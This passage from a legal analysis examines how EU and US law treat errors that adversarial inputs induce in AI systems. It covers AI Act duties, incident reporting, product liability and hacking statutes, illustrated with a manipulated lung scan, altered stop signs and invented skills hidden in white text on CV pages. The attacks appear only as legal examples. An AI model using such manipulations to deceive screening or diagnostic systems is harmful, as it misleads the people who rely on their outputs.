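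The broad reading seems better, but no court can settle the question until the article applies. A provider gains little from the narrow reading anyway, because an applicant who falls outside paragraph 5 probably falls under paragraph 4, which covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people.

Under either reading, a well-prepared application is not necessarily an attack. An applicant who describes real experience in words the software scores highly may get a higher score without causing an error, because the score may now be right. But if an applicant hides invented skills in white text on a white page and the software ranks them on those skills, they have induced an error.

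### Robustness or security

Voluntary frameworks also differ in where they place adversarial inputs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for assessing AI products from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It places adversarial inputs under robustness, one of five risk areas within reliability, alongside performance in standard cases and uncertainty estimation. Safety and security form a separate part of the catalogue.

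NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) treats "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft as common security concerns. The AI Act similarly puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

The choice of framework affects who tests a system against attack. A company that follows the Fraunhofer catalogue would probably give the job to the people who measure accuracy, and one that follows NIST would give it to its security team. If a supplier and a customer use different frameworks, their contract should specify the test and who runs it.

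### Reporting an incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. An incident is serious if it has consequences such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points out that the consequences depend on how people use the output. The same wrong label may therefore be harmless in one product and reportable in another.

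The duty to report under Article 73 applies whether or not anyone caused the error on purpose. A provider normally has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died, and needs to establish only that the system probably contributed to the harm. The disadvantage is that authorities won't hear about attacks that cause no harm. If a hundred people try to fool a hiring system and none of them succeeds, the provider has nothing to report.

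Few providers can have anything to report under Article 73 before December 2027, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start on the later dates. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the Commission's guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, before those rules start.

Cybersecurity laws distinguish attacks from ordinary faults. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive (2022), hospitals and other important organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, saying whether they suspect a malicious act. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024), whose reporting rules were due to start on 11 September 2026, requires makers of many digital products to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting it. This duty does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited.

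Investigating a misclassified image takes longer than these deadlines allow, so an organisation will often have to report a suspicion and correct it later.

### The Product Liability Directive

A fine for breaching the AI Act goes to the state and does not compensate the injured person. Compensation comes under other laws, the most important new one being the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market or first go into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products released on 9 December outside both the old law and the new one.

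The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", among other things.

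Under Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A manufacturer that has paid can still try to recover the money from the attacker under national law.

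Software companies are liable for an attack only if their product was defective, and a successful attack does not by itself prove a defect. This is the reply to the objection that such liability makes them insure the public against crime. A court would have to decide how much resistance the public can expect. A product that a free tool could fool in a second probably falls short, but the answer might be different for one that withstood everything until a foreign intelligence service spent a year on it. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists.

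Manufacturers have a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence is hard to use for adversarial inputs in general, since Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, but it might work for a completely new kind of attack. Countries may keep or introduce rules that remove the defence, in some cases only for particular products.

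A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software under its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. This exception matters for adversarial errors because attackers change their methods. A supplier that can update its model but ignores a newly published attack cannot escape liability by showing that the model was sound when sold.

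None of this helps the bank, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, along with the financial consequences of these. The preamble excludes purely economic loss. If the checker accepts a forged licence and the bank loses $2,000, the bank has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law, as does a customer in whose name the forger took out the loan.

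### One missed tumour, two causes

A misread medical image is a better test because it injures someone. Suppose a hospital's software marks a lung scan as clear although it shows a tumour. The radiologist relies on that result, and the tumour spreads for six months before anyone treats it.

In the accidental version, a new scanner setting adds noise that the model handles badly. In the induced version, someone with access to the hospital's network changes the image so slightly that a doctor could still see the tumour, but the model misses it. The supplier released the software after 2 August 2028, so both Article 15 and the directive apply.

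| | Noisy scanner | Altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty under Article 15 | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
| Who must report | The supplier, to the authority for medical devices | The supplier, to the same authority, and probably the hospital, as a cybersecurity incident |
| Who pays the patient | The supplier, if the software was defective | The supplier, if the software was defective, with a possible claim against the attacker |
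| What the patient must prove | Defect, damage and the link between them | The same |

The supplier reports to the device authority in both versions because the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves most reports about medical devices to the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017). That regulation covers any malfunction that seriously harms a patient, whatever caused it. Only the hospital's extra report depends on whether there was an attacker.

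The patient has to prove the same things in both versions, but may not find them equally easy to prove. The directive offers several shortcuts:

- A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Article 15 probably counts as such a rule. A patient who relies on paragraph 5 would need some evidence of an attack, so it is safer to rely on both paragraphs.
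- A court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction "during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances". A noisy scan is an ordinary circumstance. The supplier could argue that sabotage is not, and the patient could reply that reading a scan is exactly the use the supplier had foreseen.
- If the proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and does not expect claimants to explain how an AI system works.
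- Once the patient has made a plausible case, the supplier must disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and logs. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.

The supplier may try to rebut each of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that the tumour was already untreatable on the day of the scan, so the error did not change the outcome in either version.

The third shortcut matters most to a patient who cannot find out what happened, because it applies in the same way to both causes. A person harmed by one of the bank's ten unexplained failures could also use it if the harm were an injury rather than a financial loss.

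The hospital may also owe compensation under national law if its radiologist was careless or its network was badly protected. The hospital's liability does not reduce what the supplier owes the patient, because the hospital is also a third party. If the hospital developed the software for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer.

The result reverses if the intruder instead erases the tumour from the image, so that no doctor could see it either. The software then reads the altered image correctly, so the patient would struggle to show that it was defective and would be left with claims against the hospital and the intruder. Altering the patient's record would be easier still, so the most likely attack on a patient may be one for which the model's supplier is not liable.

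### Tricking a machine under US law

American debate has concentrated on the attacker. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who deliberately damage one by transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". It creates no liability for designing or making a product with vulnerabilities. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the Act to several invented cases and found it unclear whether the Act covered them.

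In one hypothetical case, the founder of a driverless car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs, and someone is injured. A prosecutor could argue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that the altered sign transmits information to the car's computer. Courts have read "transmission" broadly where public safety is at risk, and one accepted that the term covered a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software.

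The defence could answer that the founder did not bypass any security measure or break any terms of service. The car was built to look at signs, and it would be odd to call a sign a transmission. Calo and colleagues cite a case in which a man found that pressing the buttons of an electronic poker machine in a certain order made it register him as the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable under the Act, because he had not bypassed any security.

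Under the Act, the founder has done much the same thing as a shoplifter who wears make-up that makes face recognition identify them as someone else, or a traveller who wears it past airport cameras for privacy. Calo and colleagues worry more about this problem, because they doubt that courts could punish the founder under this law without also threatening the traveller, or researchers who test whether a system is safe.

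Later developments have reduced the risk for researchers but left the stop sign case unresolved. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) found that courts disagreed about how to interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took a narrow view of what counts as exceeding authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the founder in the stop sign case never logged in to anything, so the charge would rest on damage to a computer, which *Van Buren* did not address.

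Prosecutors often don't need a hacking law, because forgery and fraud are crimes whether they target a person or a classifier. States can also ban specific methods. Florida prohibits any coating or cover that interferes with the ability to record a licence plate, and breaking this rule has been a misdemeanour since October 2025. A court only has to consider the effect on the camera, not whether the driver hacked anything.

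Suppliers face different laws. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for poor data security, could treat weak resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate unfair practice. The agency would not have to decide that tricking a machine is hacking. An injured person would more likely sue for negligence. In many states, a criminal's involvement does not excuse a company whose conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. This rule resembles Article 13 of the EU directive, except that the injured person must prove carelessness.

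Some American courts judge carelessness by comparing the yearly cost of a precaution, $B$, with the yearly probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

$$B<P\times L$$

Suppose a defence against altered scans would cost the supplier $200,000 a year, and one successful attack would cause $1 million of harm. If one successful attack is expected every 20 years, the expected loss is $50,000 a year and the supplier may reasonably omit the defence. If a free attack tool appears and the estimate rises to one every two years, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and omitting the defence becomes negligent. The software and its ordinary error rate are the same in both cases, but the supplier's legal position changes with the attack rate, which nobody has measured for medical imaging.
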